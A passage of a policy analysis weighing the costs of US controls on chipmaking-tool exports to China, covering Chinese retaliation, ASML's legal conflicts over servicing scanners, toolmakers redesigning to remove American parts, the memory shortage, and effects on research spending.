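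Japan's disputes with China in 2026 show how such restrictions can spread. Ajinomoto, a Japanese company, has more than 95% of the market for an insulating film used in chip packaging. In August it reportedly told customers in mainland China that it would cut supplies by 30% (James, 2026, *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%*). The cut followed Chinese curbs on rare earth exports, though the curbs may not have caused it. In September Japan protested against Chinese measures that would limit its exports of a chipmaking chemical (ABC News, 2026, *Japan protests as China slaps new measures against exports*).

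Such disputes could also hurt China, which can make less than 5% of the packaging film it needs. It could instead raise the share of equipment that fabs must buy from Chinese companies. If this applied only to tools that Chinese companies already make well, it would hurt foreign toolmakers without cutting off a supply that China can't replace.

CSIS argues that weaker controls don't avoid these costs. It says that no change in allied policy would persuade China to stop replacing foreign tools, and that "half measures" bring nearly all the costs of strict controls with few of the benefits. This argument is more convincing about China's industrial policy than about retaliation, because the rare earth deal of November 2025 suggests that Beijing adjusts its response to US actions.

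### Penalties in both countries

On 7 April 2026, five days after the House bill's introduction, China's State Council issued regulations against foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction. *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a state media article, says that to justify countermeasures, a foreign measure must violate international law and the basic norms of international relations, and harm China's sovereignty, security and development interests. These broad terms leave Chinese officials a great deal of discretion. IO+ reports that decrees adopted this year threaten heavy penalties for foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions.

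Suppose ASML has a contract to maintain ten scanners for SMIC when a US licence requirement for servicing takes effect. Unless BIS grants ASML a licence, it could fine the company for repairing them or restrict its supply of American parts. If ASML stops the repairs, SMIC could complain that the company broke a contract to obey a foreign law, and Beijing could penalise ASML's business in China. If the EU added the US rule to its blocking statute, ASML could also face penalties at home for complying with it.

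A contract could let ASML suspend work whenever a government refuses a licence, but a Chinese court might not accept that as an excuse. ASML would have a better defence if the restriction were Dutch rather than American. But a Dutch rule on repairs by ASML's Chinese subsidiary would, like an American one, apply outside the country that made it, and Beijing could object to it on that ground.

ASML told Dutch members of parliament that the bill could backfire and provoke Chinese retaliation, according to Stan. ASML has an interest in giving that warning, but the legal conflict is real.

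Chinese fabs depend on ASML to keep about 300 immersion scanners working, which gives Beijing a strong reason to be careful with the company. A total ban on ASML's sales and repairs in China would remove that reason, while a control limited to advanced fabs would preserve it but also leave ASML with a Chinese business that Beijing could threaten.

### Whether toolmakers could remove American parts

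American toolmakers have already responded to export controls by moving production abroad. CSIS found that the three companies' equipment sales in China were 1.1 times total US exports of chipmaking machines to China in 2016 and 3.1 times in 2024. If the three companies made nearly all those exports, the share of their Chinese sales shipped from the United States fell from about nine-tenths to about a third.

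Industry sources told CSIS that much of the shift began as a legal way to avoid controls that covered only exports from the United States. In 2020 KLA's chief executive told investors that he expected a new rule to affect tools built in California, but KLA also had factories in Israel and Singapore. Lam has since built its largest factory in Malaysia.

CSIS counts lost American manufacturing jobs as a cost of controls that cover only tools shipped from the United States. It recommends strict use of the foreign direct product (FDP) and US-person rules, which apply wherever a company builds the tool. A mandate based on the FDP rule would therefore give American companies less reason to move factories abroad, but would give foreign companies more reason to remove American technology from their tools.

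Redesigning a machine to remove US technology is much harder than moving a factory. Suri expects that it would be "extremely challenging" for ASML. The company could try to use more Japanese lasers in its DUV scanners, but the chips inside could still bring the scanners under the FDP rule. Its EUV machines would still need light sources from California.

A maker of etching or cleaning tools might find it easier, especially if it has no important American factory. CSIS quotes a Japanese executive who said his company would develop "duplicate supply chains", one for each bloc. The company would still have to find chips made without American equipment and pay for two sets of suppliers.

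The Act's five-year limit also makes a redesign less attractive. Suppose a company could protect €200 million of profit a year by spending €500 million on a new design that takes three years to develop. If the controls ended after five years, the redesign would earn back only €400 million in the remaining two years. The company might still go ahead if it expected Congress to renew the law, or BIS to keep similar rules.

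American parts suppliers would lose sales even if a toolmaker replaced only some of its American components. The United States would also lose influence over future machines. That risk grows if Washington uses the rule often, because a redesign would then also protect the toolmaker against later controls.

### Older chips and the memory shortage

A countrywide ban on immersion scanners would also slow the growth of fabs that make chips for cars and appliances. Fabs can make the oldest of these chips with dry scanners, so the ban would most affect the newer ones. Buyers could face higher prices if other countries didn't add capacity in time.

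Memory is a particular concern. *SEMI warns Trump admin against meddling in memory market* (Wang, 2026) describes a historic shortage driven by AI. SEMI warned in July that government intervention in memory prices or production could make the shortage worse. SEMI is an industry association with an interest in opposing such intervention, and its warning wasn't about the MATCH Act. But the bill's April lists of named chipmakers include both CXMT and YMTC, and limiting their expansion would remove a source of new supply during the shortage.

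Supporters can answer that scanners kept out of China would print chips somewhere else. According to CSIS, Dassen told investors in 2024 that ASML bases its forecasts on global demand for wafers, regardless of which country makes them. He may be right in the long run, since a scanner in South Korea can print as many wafers as one in China. But a chipmaker that hasn't started building a fab will need years before it can use the scanner.

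CSIS also found that foreign chipmakers hesitate to invest in older chips because they fear that Chinese overproduction will drive down prices. Slower growth in Chinese production could make those investments more attractive and leave the world less dependent on Chinese chips, but costs would be higher in the meantime.

A servicing ban would be harder to offset because it would reduce the output of machines already in use and wouldn't give another fab a replacement. Granting repair licences for ordinary fabs would limit the damage from breakdowns, but it wouldn't stop Chinese companies from moving scanners from those fabs to advanced lines.

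### Money for research

ASML spent €4.7 billion on research and development in 2025, or 14.4% of its sales. If it kept that share, losing €2.7 billion of sales would cut this spending by about €390 million a year, and losing all €6.5 billion of the blocked sales would cut it by about €940 million a year.

It wouldn't have to cut research that much. It returned €8.5 billion to shareholders in 2025, so it could protect its research by paying out less. Its total sales are growing by about €12 billion in 2026, and even without any Chinese sales, it would take in more that year than its worldwide total in 2025. The research argument is more persuasive for companies that depend more on China or whose other sales are growing slowly.

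CSIS rejects the argument on different grounds, using a comparison it admits is extreme. Selling nuclear submarines to China would also fund American research, but Chinese engineers would gain far more by taking the submarines apart. The comparison fits new models better than those China already has. China has about 300 immersion scanners, so its engineers would learn little from another of the same model, while ASML would still earn tens of millions of euros from the sale.
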